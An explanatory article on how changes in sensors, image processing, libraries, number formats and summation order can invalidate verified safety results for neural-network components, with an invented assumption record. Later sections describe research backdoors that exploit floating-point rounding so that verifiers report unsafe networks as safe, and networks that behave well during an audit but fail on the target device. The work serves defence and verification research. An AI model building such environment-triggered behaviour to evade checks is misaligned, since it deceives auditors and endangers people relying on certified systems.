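# Keeping a verified machine-learning component valid when its hardware, sensors or software change

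## Why a safety result depends on where the component runs

A learned component is software that gets its behavior from training on examples. Most learned components today are neural networks, which compute long chains of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between one sum and the next. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to read scans, and aviation engineers have built them for collision avoidance. Mistakes in these uses can injure people, so engineers verify a component before release by checking it against a safety requirement and documenting the result and the evidence for it.

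Engineers obtain a safety result in one deployment environment, which consists of a particular sensor, processor, number format, set of software libraries, and compiler with its settings. Parts of this environment change all the time. A library gets an update, a supplier discontinues a chip, or a clinic buys a new scanner. The model file stays the same and the component keeps producing plausible answers without crashing, but the safety result may no longer apply to those answers.

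### Proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving a statement about the model, usually that for every input that meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and picks one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its properties: the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing. A proof of this property covers every combination of measurements in the stated ranges, including combinations that were never tested. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, and it is sound if every statement it declares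 true is true.

Testing supports a weaker claim than formal verification does. Engineers run the component on examples with known answers and count the mistakes, ideally scenario by scenario (night driving, rain, a merge onto an expressway). The estimated error rate carries over to real use only if the test examples resemble the inputs the component will receive there. Testing is often the only option for large vision models. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, and it is unclear how to express "there is a car in this image" as a formal property.

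The best-known formal result is the robustness certificate, a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the model's answer. Take a toy screening model with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and two scores:

recall = 3x₁ + x₂  
clear = −3x₂

The model chooses the class with the higher score. The margin is the chosen class's score minus the other class's score, which is 3x₁ + 4x₂ when the answer is "recall". For the input (0.2, 0.1), the scores are 0.7 and −0.3, so the margin is 1.0. Moving the input by a distance ε can lower the margin by at most 5ε, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The answer therefore stays "recall" for any disturbance smaller than 0.2.

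Real networks need a bound on sensitivity instead of the exact figure 5. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) builds on a method in which a program computes such a bound, L, from the weights and then checks that the margin exceeds L × ε for every competing class. The check takes milliseconds per input. It is conservative because L overestimates how fast the margin can fall.

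### From the scene to the action

A sensor turns light or sound into numbers, and two sensors pointed at the same thing produce different numbers. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested an unchanged hospital model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. With the best image preparation tried, the model's head measurements were off by 16.12 mm on average, and a 6.9-fold gap between the devices remained. Software cannot flag this error by itself because a circumference that is 16 mm wrong is still a well-formed number.

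A camera sensor's firmware, the software its maker builds in, adjusts color and sharpness and often compresses the image. The manufacturer can change this processing in a routine update. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment on phones by Cidon and colleagues, in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on at least one phone model. Differences in compression format and image processing contributed substantially. Audio components have the same weakness, for instance when a codec clips the peaks of a signal.

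Next, an application decodes the file into pixels. The JPEG standard does not require every decoder to produce the same bits, and in *SysNoise* (2023) researchers at SenseTime, Yale and Beihang found that common libraries such as OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg decode the same file into different images, partly because some use a faster, less accurate version of the decoding transform. The order of the color channels can also be wrong. Some models need red-green-blue input and others blue-green-red, but a model will run on either. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) uses the term "silent errors" for cases like this, where the evaluation runs to the end but some of the predictions are wrong.

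Most image models accept only one input size, so the application also has to resize images. In the ultrasound study, stretching each image to the required shape without preserving its proportions tripled the average error to 49.45 mm. Every measurement was too small, because the ellipse fitted to a head squeezed along one axis is too small. Other resizing differences are harder to spot. Software that shrinks an image should smooth it first (antialiasing). According to the *Resize* documentation for torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, the same call can give different images depending on the data type of the input, because one code path smooths and the other may not. Torchvision 0.17 changed the default so that both paths smooth. An application that relied on the old default gets different pixel values after the update, even though its own code is unchanged.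 Shocher (2026) shows in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* that halving an image twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step.

The pixels then go to an inference library, which executes the network, often after a compiler has rearranged it for speed. These tools may merge neighboring layers or choose among several algorithms for the same operation, and the choice can vary with the workload. They can also define the same operation differently. For example, a pooling layer slides a window over an array and keeps the largest value at each position, but libraries differ on whether to include a window that extends past the edge. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive a network, does not specify the order of operations.

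The processor that carries out the additions and multiplications can also fail without reporting an error. NVIDIA notes in a white paper on floating-point arithmetic that its graphics processors (GPUs) have no status flag to indicate that a calculation overflowed or lost digits to rounding.

Finally, a safety result depends on the decision threshold, the score at which an output triggers an action. A clinic might recall a woman for further tests when her mammogram scores above 0.6, a threshold someone chose using scores from the old equipment. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.05, the model still ranks the patients in the same order, but the clinic recalls more of them.

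### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers inexactly. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, much like scientific notation. The float32 format, the usual default in machine learning, keeps 24 binary digits (about 7 decimal digits), while float64 keeps 53 (about 16 decimal) and float16 keeps 11 (about 3 decimal). After each operation, the processor rounds the result, normally to the nearest number the format can hold. Each rounding introduces a relative error of at most about 6 parts in 100 million in float32 and 1 part in 2,000 in float16. Some devices use 8-bit integers, which can represent only 256 values.

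These errors are small compared with the number being rounded, but they can be large compared with the final result if that number then cancels. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, float32 numbers are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent 16,777,217. That number is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0, whereas float64 has enough digits to give the correct answer, 1.

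Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, still in float32, cancels the large terms first and gives 1. The order of addition can therefore change the result on a processor, even though it makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

A network performs such sums constantly because each neuron adds up products of weights and inputs, often hundreds or thousands of them. Parallel processors split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and combine the results. The split depends on the chip, the library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the device processes together. The NVIDIA white paper describes three ways of summing the same four products. All three follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, but their results can differ. One uses a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. With five significant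 digits and x = 1.0008, the fused instruction gives 0.0016006 for x² − 1, while separate steps give 0.0016000.

Identical mathematics therefore need not give bit-identical results, meaning results equal in every stored bit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that PyTorch does not guarantee such results across releases or platforms, or even between an item computed alone and the same item computed in a batch. A computation labelled with a number format may also use less precision than that format provides. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default runs float32 convolutions (the sliding weighted sums in image models) in a mode that reads only the first 10 bits of each input's fraction. Engineers cannot always look up what the chip does, either. According to *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, Nvidia's 2020 documentation did not specify the order of accumulation or the rounding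 in its matrix-multiplication units.

### The network on paper and the network on the device

One set of weights therefore defines two networks. The exact-arithmetic network is a function on real numbers, computed without rounding. The deployed network is the function that the deployment environment computes. Szász and colleagues write these as f(x; θ) and r(x; θ, 𝓔), where θ denotes the weights and 𝓔 denotes everything in the environment that affects the calculation. If the order of addition varies from run to run, r gives a set of possible outputs for a single input, and a safety proof has to hold for all of them. The rounding deviation is the distance between the two networks' outputs.

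Most verifiers analyze f, the mathematical function, so a property they prove can still fail for r, the code that runs. For example, some networks use the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), between layers. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it can. Manino and colleagues give a counterexample in which the result falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

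In the toy model, a certificate for ε = 0.19 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.95 = 0.05. If rounding shifts each score by at most δ, the margin shifts by at most 2δ, so the answer is safe on the device as long as 2δ stays below 0.05. Float32 easily meets that condition here. In tests on three small image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search over test images found none at the distances people normally certify. This is reassuring for models with ordinary weights in float32, but a failed search is weaker than a proof, and an attacker who controls the weights can deliberately make the rounding error large.

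### Three routes to a broken result

A change in the environment can affect the safety result in three ways, and it helps to consider what would happen if the device computed without rounding.

If the old and new devices would agree exactly without rounding, the change affects the component through *numerical differences*. Examples include a new summation order and a shorter number format, although with 8-bit integers the differences are no longer tiny. An engineer can keep the proof by showing that the rounding deviation stays within the spare margin.

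A *changed computation* is one where the devices would give different outputs even without rounding. For example, a library that handles the edge of a pooling layer differently computes a different function. A proof about the old function does not cover the new one, however large the proof's margins were.

With *changed inputs*, the network and its arithmetic stay the same, but the numbers going in are different. A certificate for the old image remains true, but the new image is a different point with its own margin. Even a very small change can move an image out of the certified region. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, and Murray certifies them at a distance of 0.141. Raising each of the 3,072 values by one step out of 255, which no viewer would notice, moves the image by √3072 / 255, or about 0.217. Test results also become less reliable, because the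 test set no longer represents what the sensor delivers.

*SysNoise* allows a rough comparison of the routes. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to 76.39% accuracy and then varied one part of the environment at a time.

| Change | Route | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| float32 to float16 | numerical differences | 0.00 |
| float32 to 8-bit integers | numerical differences | 0.06 |
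| Pooling at the edges | changed computation | 1.24 |
| Image decoder | changed inputs | 0.98 |
| Resizing method | changed inputs | 0.75 on average, 1.69 at worst |
| Color conversion | changed inputs | 0.09 |
| All combined | all three | 3.95 |

For this model, the arithmetic reduced average accuracy the least, although it gets most of the attention in the verification literature. But an average loss of 0.00 can occur when the model newly misclassifies some images and corrects as many others, and a single misclassified image within the certified distance refutes a certificate. The effects also do not simply add up. Switching to 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 points when added to the other changes, so an engineer who approves each change separately can miss the loss they cause together.

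## Recording what the verified result assumes

Engineers can judge a change only if they know the conditions under which they obtained the safety result. An assumption record lists those conditions, with a check for each. The best time to write it is during verification, because details such as a compiler flag or a camera's sharpening level are hard to reconstruct a year later.

### Deployment assumptions in AMLAS

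AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The last of its six stages covers deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, require engineers to check their assumptions about the hardware when they integrate the model, and to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation. In one example, a car has a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight, so it measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. In another, the developers of a cancer-screening model must define which types and configurations of X-ray device may supply its images.

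*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds a dedicated document, the deployment assumptions log, which lists the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs that the engineers expect. Before release, the engineers compare the real platform with the log. If something differs, they must show that the difference does not compromise the system's safety requirements. For a newer library, they must do enough verification to establish that it is backward compatible. They then test the component on its platform, and they repeat these steps for every later update.

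Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign detector that moves from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a lighter library for small devices. The hardware matches the log exactly, but the new library stores the weights at lower precision, so the engineers rerun the verification on the device. For proofs, AMLAS also requires the safety case to argue that the formal model adequately represents the learned model and its operating environment.

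Under AMLAS, the engineer decides how much detail to record in the log. "TensorFlow Lite on edge device X" would be an acceptable entry, even though it does not specify the number format, compiler settings or batch size.

### What an entry contains

Each entry needs the assumed value, the part of the safety result that relies on it, and a check. The check should have a tolerance and, where possible, test what the component does instead of reading a label.

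*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive a tolerance. One of the networks it describes estimates an aircraft's weight. The designers required an R² (the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates explain) of at least 0.83, and the trained network reached 0.841. From that gap, Valot and colleagues calculated that no output may change by more than 0.008 when the network leaves the training framework. On 4,288 test samples, float32 changed the outputs by at most 0.0000007 and float16 by at most 0.003. The bfloat16 format, which has only 8 bits of precision, changed them by up to 0.02, exceeding the tolerance.

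With a tolerance like this, a maintenance team can rerun stored inputs and compare the new outputs with the stored ones without knowing the true weights. But the comparison covers only the sampled inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

### A complete record for an invented classifier

The following component and all its values are invented. A slow factory vehicle carries a camera, and a classifier gives each image an obstacle score between 0 and 1. The vehicle brakes when the score exceeds 0.40.

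In tests, the component missed 18 of 12,000 obstacle images, where the requirement allowed 36. Engineers also proved that, for 400 reference images, the score stays above 0.40 under any disturbance up to a distance of 0.1. The verifier analyzed the exact-arithmetic network and guaranteed a score of at least 0.42. This leaves a rounding allowance of 0.02, so the proof holds on the vehicle as long as the rounding deviation stays below that. Each hash in the table is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents.

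| Condition | Value | What relies on it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Model K20, 1280 × 720 pixels | Test: every image came from this model | Read the model number at start-up |
| Camera firmware | 4.2.1, sharpening off, exposure at most 8 ms | Test and proof: both used images with this processing | Read version and settings; photograph a test chart |
| Mounting | 1.10 m above the floor, tilted 12° down | Test | Measure after every service |
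| Calibration | Lens-correction file, hash 7c1e… | Test and proof | Compare the hash; photograph a grid |
| Decoder | OpenCV 4.12 | Test and proof | Decode five stored files and compare every pixel |
| Resizing | Crop to 720 × 720, shrink to 224 × 224 in one step; bilinear, antialiasing on; red-green-blue order | Test and proof | Process a stored frame and compare the resulting array |
| Model file | PyTorch weights, hash 9f3a… | Test and proof | Compare the hash |
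| Conversion | PyTorch 2.9 exporter, ONNX operator set 18 | Proof: the verifier read the exported file | Run both versions on the 400 images; scores must agree within 0.0001 |
| Libraries and driver | PyTorch 2.9.0, CUDA 12.8, cuDNN 9.10, driver 570 | Test and rounding allowance | Print the versions; rerun the reference inputs |
| Compiler | GCC 13 for the camera code, no fast-math option; no compiler for the network | Test and rounding allowance | Compare the build log |
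| Number format | float32, with reduced-precision modes off | Rounding allowance | Set the switches at start-up; rerun the reference inputs |
| Very small numbers | Kept, not replaced by zero | Rounding allowance | Halve the smallest normal float32 number; the result must not be zero |
| Batch size | 1 | Rounding allowance | Reject any other size in code |
| Processor | Nvidia RTX A2000 | Rounding allowance | Read the device name |
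| Partitioning | Decoding and resizing on the CPU, all layers on the GPU | Test and rounding allowance | Inspect a profiler log |
| Decision threshold | Brake above 0.40 | Test and proof | Replay one stored frame that scores 0.39 and one that scores 0.41 |

The third column matters because the two results can fail separately. If a mechanic remounts the camera 20 cm lower, the proof about the 400 stored images still holds, but the 12,000 test images no longer show what the vehicle sees. Raising the threshold to 0.45 undermines both results, because the vehicle will miss more obstacles and a guaranteed score of 0.42 will no longer make it brake.

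Partitioning is the assignment of each part of the computation to a processor. Engineers may not have chosen it, because deployment frameworks often assign the work at run time. A framework may also convert some matrix multiplications to a shorter number format at run time so that they can run on an accelerator, as Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) point out in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*. The entry should therefore come from a log of what happened on the device, because the design document only shows what was intended.

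Software can run most of these checks at start-up and some during operation, but a person has to check the mounting with a tape measure. The entries are also useful where the law requires technical documentation.

### Settings that version numbers do not reveal

Version numbers would fill much of this table but miss settings that change the arithmetic. The best-documented case is TensorFloat-32 (TF32), the reduced-precision mode that PyTorch uses for convolutions. Nvidia introduced TF32 with its Ampere GPUs. It ignores the last 13 of the 23 fraction bits in a float32 number, but it keeps the range of float32 and adds the products in float32, so the numbers still look like ordinary float32 numbers.

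From version 1.7 to version 1.11, PyTorch used TF32 by default on these GPUs for matrix multiplications and convolutions. The PyTorch developers' note *PyTorch and TensorFloat32* collects the complaints that followed. TF32 has 10 bits of fraction, so neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, and multiplying the one-by-one matrices [1.0] and [1.0001] gave exactly 1. Users who moved the same program from an older Nvidia card to a new one got different results without any warning. One asked how a change of GPU could raise a model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 88 to 96. Staff at Meta wondered why operations that were supposed to use float32 ran faster than the chip's float32 limit.

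PyTorch's developers agreed to turn TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications, and did so in version 1.12. Upgrading from 1.11 therefore made the arithmetic more precise, but it still changed the deployed network. The developers left TF32 on for convolutions because few, if any, of the complaints were about convolutions. PyTorch's documentation of June 2026 still lists both defaults. Image classifiers often consist mainly of convolutions, so the entry "PyTorch 2.9, float32" for a recent Nvidia GPU can describe a network that mostly runs with 10-bit fractions.

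The remedy is to set the mode explicitly at start-up. For convolutions, the current command is `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision = "ieee"`, and PyTorch plans to deprecate the older `allow_tf32` switches. Reading the setting may not show which mode is in use. A user working from the 2.9 documentation reported in the forum thread *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`* that the more general setting named in the title printed "none" by default, which is neither of the two modes.

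A record that names TF32 is incomplete unless it also names the processor. According to PyTorch, AMD's MI300 GPUs round down when they add up products in this mode, whereas Nvidia's round to the nearest number. The AMD errors are two to three times as large and tend to fall in the same direction, so they can build up over a long sum.

The processor's handling of very small numbers is another hidden setting. Float32 has full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Between there and zero it has *subnormal* numbers, which have fewer significant digits and are slow to process on some processors. Intel-type processors therefore have two switches. One makes the processor treat subnormal inputs as zero, and the other replaces subnormal results with zero, as a contributor to the discussion *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals* explains.

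A program can have both switches on without its developers knowing. In *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!*, moyix (2022) traced a warning that appeared while loading a language model to gevent, one of 158 shared libraries the process had loaded. Gevent is a networking library with no need for unusual arithmetic, but its developers had compiled it with `-Ofast`, which turns on `-ffast-math`. The compiler therefore added start-up code that turned on both switches for the entire process. A scan of the Python package index found 49 packages that had at some point shipped such a library, and more than 2,500 packages could pass the effect on to any program that used them.

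Software in the image chain can also cause this problem. Poplawski (2015) found in *-ffast-math issues* that the image-decoding library libopenjpeg did the same to all code that ran after it. An engineer could therefore swap the image decoder, confirm that the pixels are identical, and still have changed the network's arithmetic. Haley (2022) calls the problem insidious in *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic* because people get slightly inaccurate results and do not notice.

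According to GNU's release notes, GCC 13 no longer adds the start-up code to shared libraries, and LLVM's *Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default* (2024) made the same change in Clang. However, libraries built with older compilers remain in use. A main program that Clang compiles with `-ffast-math` also still turns on the switches for every library it loads, and the option `-mdaz-ftz` restores the old behavior for shared libraries. The check in the table should therefore run inside the finished application, after all libraries have loaded.

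Losing numbers below 10⁻³⁸ will rarely change a float32 classifier's scores noticeably. The risk is greater with float16, whose subnormal range begins at about 0.00006. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, the float16 matrix instructions replace subnormal numbers with zero, and PyTorch uses these instructions by default when a model makes predictions. An environment variable set in the operating system, not in the program, selects an alternative, so two machines with the same chip and identical software versions can compute different functions.

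### What an ONNX file leaves open

The ONNX file that a verifier reads stores the weights and a graph of operators such as convolution and pooling. The file's hash does not fully determine what the network computes, because the file omits many details, including the order of arithmetic operations.

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a model can be described. Level 0 is the pure mathematics. Level 1 adds the number format and what happens on overflow, for instance when a signed 8-bit integer at its maximum of 127 increases by 1. Level 2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. Level 3 assigns each operation to a hardware unit and fixes the rounding rule. ONNX only roughly reaches level 0, because some operator definitions lack critical details. It stores number formats but does not define overflow,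 so it falls short of level 1. The assumption record therefore has to cover everything from level 1 upward.

The runtimes that execute the file can also differ in the sequence of operations they use to compute the same node. According to the ONNX specification, a runtime that lacks its own implementation of a function may instead execute the function's body, which defines it using simpler operators.

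Converting a network from one framework to another can change the mathematical function it computes. Gauffriau and colleagues compared max pooling in two training frameworks, Keras and PyTorch. When the window does not fit the image, Keras adds padding on the right and bottom only, while PyTorch adds it on all sides. For example, a window two values wide might move two places at a time along the row 1, 5, 4. Padding on the right gives the windows (1, 5) and (4), so the output is 5, 4. Padding on both sides gives (1) and (5, 4), so the output is 1, 5. Both outputs have two values, so the next layer will accept either. A correct conversion needs an explicit padding layer before the pooling. The invented record includes a comparison of the two versions' scores because conversion can introduce errors like this one.

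The property that the verifier proves is also written in a file format, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that the first version gave users no way to state which number type the verifier should assume. It also allowed only one network per query, so people merged several ONNX files before verification and proved a property of a file that nobody deployed. Version 2.0 adds number types and multiple networks. Roy and colleagues stress that engineers need to record both the VNN-LIB version and the ONNX version, which they sometimes omit. The model file contains the ONNX operator-set version.

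ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning an exact mathematical definition of what a file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a restricted part of the standard called the safety-related profile, or SONNX. Jenn, of the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry, presented the group's first results and its aim of making ONNX suitable for safety-critical industries in the conference talk *SONNX* (2026).

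*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, specifies each operator in words, mathematics and examples, including any restrictions that the profile places on its inputs. It also provides a formal specification, an implementation with a computer-checked proof that it matches that specification, and C code that a tool extracts from the implementation. An engineer could then cite a precise definition of each operator in the record and compare the vehicle's software with it. So far the offshoot covers only a subset of operators, and Roy and colleagues report that the working group has not announced a release date for the profile.

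## Checking whether the proof covers the arithmetic on the device

An assumption record can list the processor, number format and libraries correctly even when the proof accounts for none of them. Anyone who relies on a proof needs to know whether the verifier bounded the outputs of the exact-arithmetic network or those of the deployed network. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, most publications in the field rely on the unstated assumption that a guarantee about the ONNX file also holds for the running implementation.

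The device rounds when it runs the network, and the verifier, which is also a program, rounds when it computes its bounds. A verifier can account fully for its own rounding without accounting for the device's.

### False proofs from a complete verifier

MIPVerify is a complete verifier, so given enough time it either proves a property or produces a counterexample. It solves an optimization problem to find the input within the allowed distance that has the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, no input within that distance can change the answer. A commercial solver does the optimization in float64.

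In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that contradict MIPVerify's proofs. They used two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for photographs (CIFAR-10). They allowed each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1 for the digits and 2/255 for the photographs.

They first dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the image with the smallest margin in the allowed region. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel to that image, kept the changes that lowered the margin, and stopped if PyTorch chose the wrong class.

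Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a region that MIPVerify had reported as safe. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. A method based on matrix multiplication accounted for 8 on the same GPU with the same weights, so whether the search could refute a proof depended on the algorithm the library used.

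These images are contrived, since the search tuned their brightness to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. Jia and Rinard still reject the remedy of verifying at a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the verifier gives no bound on its own numerical error, so nobody knows whether the reduction is large enough. The network's designer can also make the error larger.

Jia and Rinard's test of CROWN supports both sides of this argument. CROWN is an incomplete verifier, so it sometimes fails to prove a true property. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because it overestimates how much the scores can change and so needs a larger margin. But when Jia and Rinard built their own network, they also got a false proof from CROWN, and they found counterexamples to it for all five implementations.

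In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. They added a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on, to a digit classifier. When the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network answered with the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the proof allowed changes of up to 0.1, so an allowed change could make the network misclassify any test image. MIPVerify should therefore have reported an error rate of 100%, but it reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

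The switch relied on a sum in which two very large numbers cancel and leave a small one. The network added the terms in an order that preserved the small number, but the solver's calculation lost it, so the switch stayed off in the verifier's version of the network. Three different solvers also produced false proofs for a simpler network built on the same principle, at every setting that Zombori and colleagues tried.

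They also found that changing every weight randomly by about one part in a billion defends against this particular attack, because the large numbers then no longer cancel exactly. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In about half of the random draws, the change permanently disabled the backdoor. In a draw where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. To use this defense, the engineer has to deploy the altered network or repeat the check with several draws.

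Zombori and colleagues point out that the problem remains if the verifier uses higher precision than the device. An attacker could then exploit a rounding error that occurs on the device but not in the verifier.

### Proving a property of the deployed network

Two of the same researchers, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, developed that idea with Szász in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Their deployed verification problem is to prove that, for every x′ in the region, the property holds for every output in r(x′; θ, 𝓔), not only for the exact-arithmetic output f(x′; θ).

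Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact-arithmetic output, and practically sound if they always contain the outputs of the deployed network. They show that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a counterexample for the exact-arithmetic network may also not exist in the floating-point version, as researchers have found on some benchmarks from the field's annual competition.

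Many sound verifiers use interval arithmetic. They keep a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value, and after each operation they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between the two.

The device's value stays between the tool's lower and upper bounds if the tool uses the device's number format and adds the terms in the device's order. At each addition, the device rounds its sum to a nearby number, while the tool rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up. So if the bounds contain the device's partial sum before an addition, they also contain it afterwards. This argument fails if the device adds in a different order, because its partial sums are then different quantities, for which the tool computed no bounds.

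For example, suppose a neuron's four products are 2²⁴, −2²⁴, 1 and 1, in float32. Their exact sum is 2.

| Order of addition | Device's result | Interval bounds in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right: ((2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1) + 1 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Right to left: ((1 + 1) − 2²⁴) + 2²⁴ | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Neighboring pairs: (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + (1 + 1) | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Alternate terms: (2²⁴ + 1) + (−2²⁴ + 1) | 1 | 1 to 3 |
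| Ones added to 2²⁴ first: ((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | 0 to 4 |

In every row, the bounds contain the device's result. But a verifier that adds from left to right calculates the sum as exactly 2. If safety requires the sum to exceed 1.5, that proof is correct for the exact-arithmetic network but false on a device that adds alternate terms separately. A processor with two adders might well do this, sending every other term to each adder and then combining the totals.

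The table also shows that trying a few orders is not enough. An engineer who tried the first three would get 2 every time and might conclude that the order does not matter. There are 15 ways to add the four numbers two at a time. Nine give 2, four give 1 and two give 0. For n numbers there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) ways, which is more than 34 million for ten numbers and about 8 × 10²¹ for twenty. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

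One solution is to find out which order of additions the device uses and prove the property for that order. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations across different hardware, mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order for a given combination of software and hardware. The proof is useful only if that order stays fixed. Cordeiro and colleagues report that PyTorch and Keras let users fix the library's choice of algorithm, while the ONNX runtime does not.

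The alternative is to allow for the worst rounding error that any order could cause, as Murray's corrected certificate does. The resulting bounds are wider, so fewer inputs pass.

### One network with two behaviors

Szász and colleagues then built a digit classifier to show how much the two problems can differ. With the same weights and images, it classified 98.11% of the MNIST images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. The result depended on the precision, the library, whether a CPU or a GPU ran the network, and the batch size. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so at 0.11% the network is systematically wrong.

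As in the table above, a sum can be zero in one environment and nonzero in another. An attacker can use such a sum as a switch for a harmful behavior. A thorough search over images could find the pixel that triggers Zombori's backdoor, but here the trigger is the environment itself. An auditor can therefore test any number of images on an office workstation, see only the good behavior, and approve a component that fails on the vehicle.

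Researchers ran ten configurations of existing verifiers on networks with hidden behavior. This behavior depended on numerical precision in one test and on the order of addition in the others. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest of the order tests, meaning that they reported a network as safe even though it misbehaves in some deployment environment.

The precision result follows from how these tools work. For the earlier example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier that computes in float64 proves that the result is 1, while a float32 device computes 0. The tool's careful rounding doesn't prevent this mismatch, because it only accounts for rounding errors in the tool's own arithmetic.

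Passing one of the easier order tests would not be strong evidence that a verifier is sound, because a tool can pass by happening to add the terms in the same order as the device. The researchers designed these networks to misbehave, so the results prove that the verifiers are not practically sound, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary network violates its proof.

### What the available tools cover

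The question about f or r has a known answer for many tools. Murray surveys them, and Jia and Rinard describe MIPVerify.

| Tool | What its proof covers | Rounding inside the tool |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV | Exact-arithmetic network | Not accounted for |
| MIPVerify | Exact-arithmetic network | Not accounted for |
| The certifier of Tobler and colleagues | Exact-arithmetic network | None, because it computes with exact fractions |
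| GPUPoly, as the ERAN toolkit runs it | Network executed in float64 | Bounds rounded outward |
| GPUPoly, with float32 weights and inputs | Network executed in float32 | Bounds rounded outward |

A proof may assume a different number format from the one the device uses. ERAN, a verification toolkit from ETH Zurich, always passes float64 values to GPUPoly, so a user who verifies a float32 classifier this way gets a proof about float64 execution, while the device runs float32. Murray had to modify ERAN's code to obtain a float32 analysis.

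GPUPoly's developers also say that its proofs hold for any order of addition, and Murray takes this claim as given. According to Murray's description, the tool widens each product by one step of the number format in both directions and adds nothing further for the additions. This widening is too small for some sums. For example, if the products are 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and ten ones, adding them in that order in float32 with the widening gives bounds of roughly 7 and 13 around the exact sum of 10. A device that adds the ones to 2²⁴ one at a time before subtracting 2²⁴ loses all ten to rounding and gets 0, which is outside those bounds.

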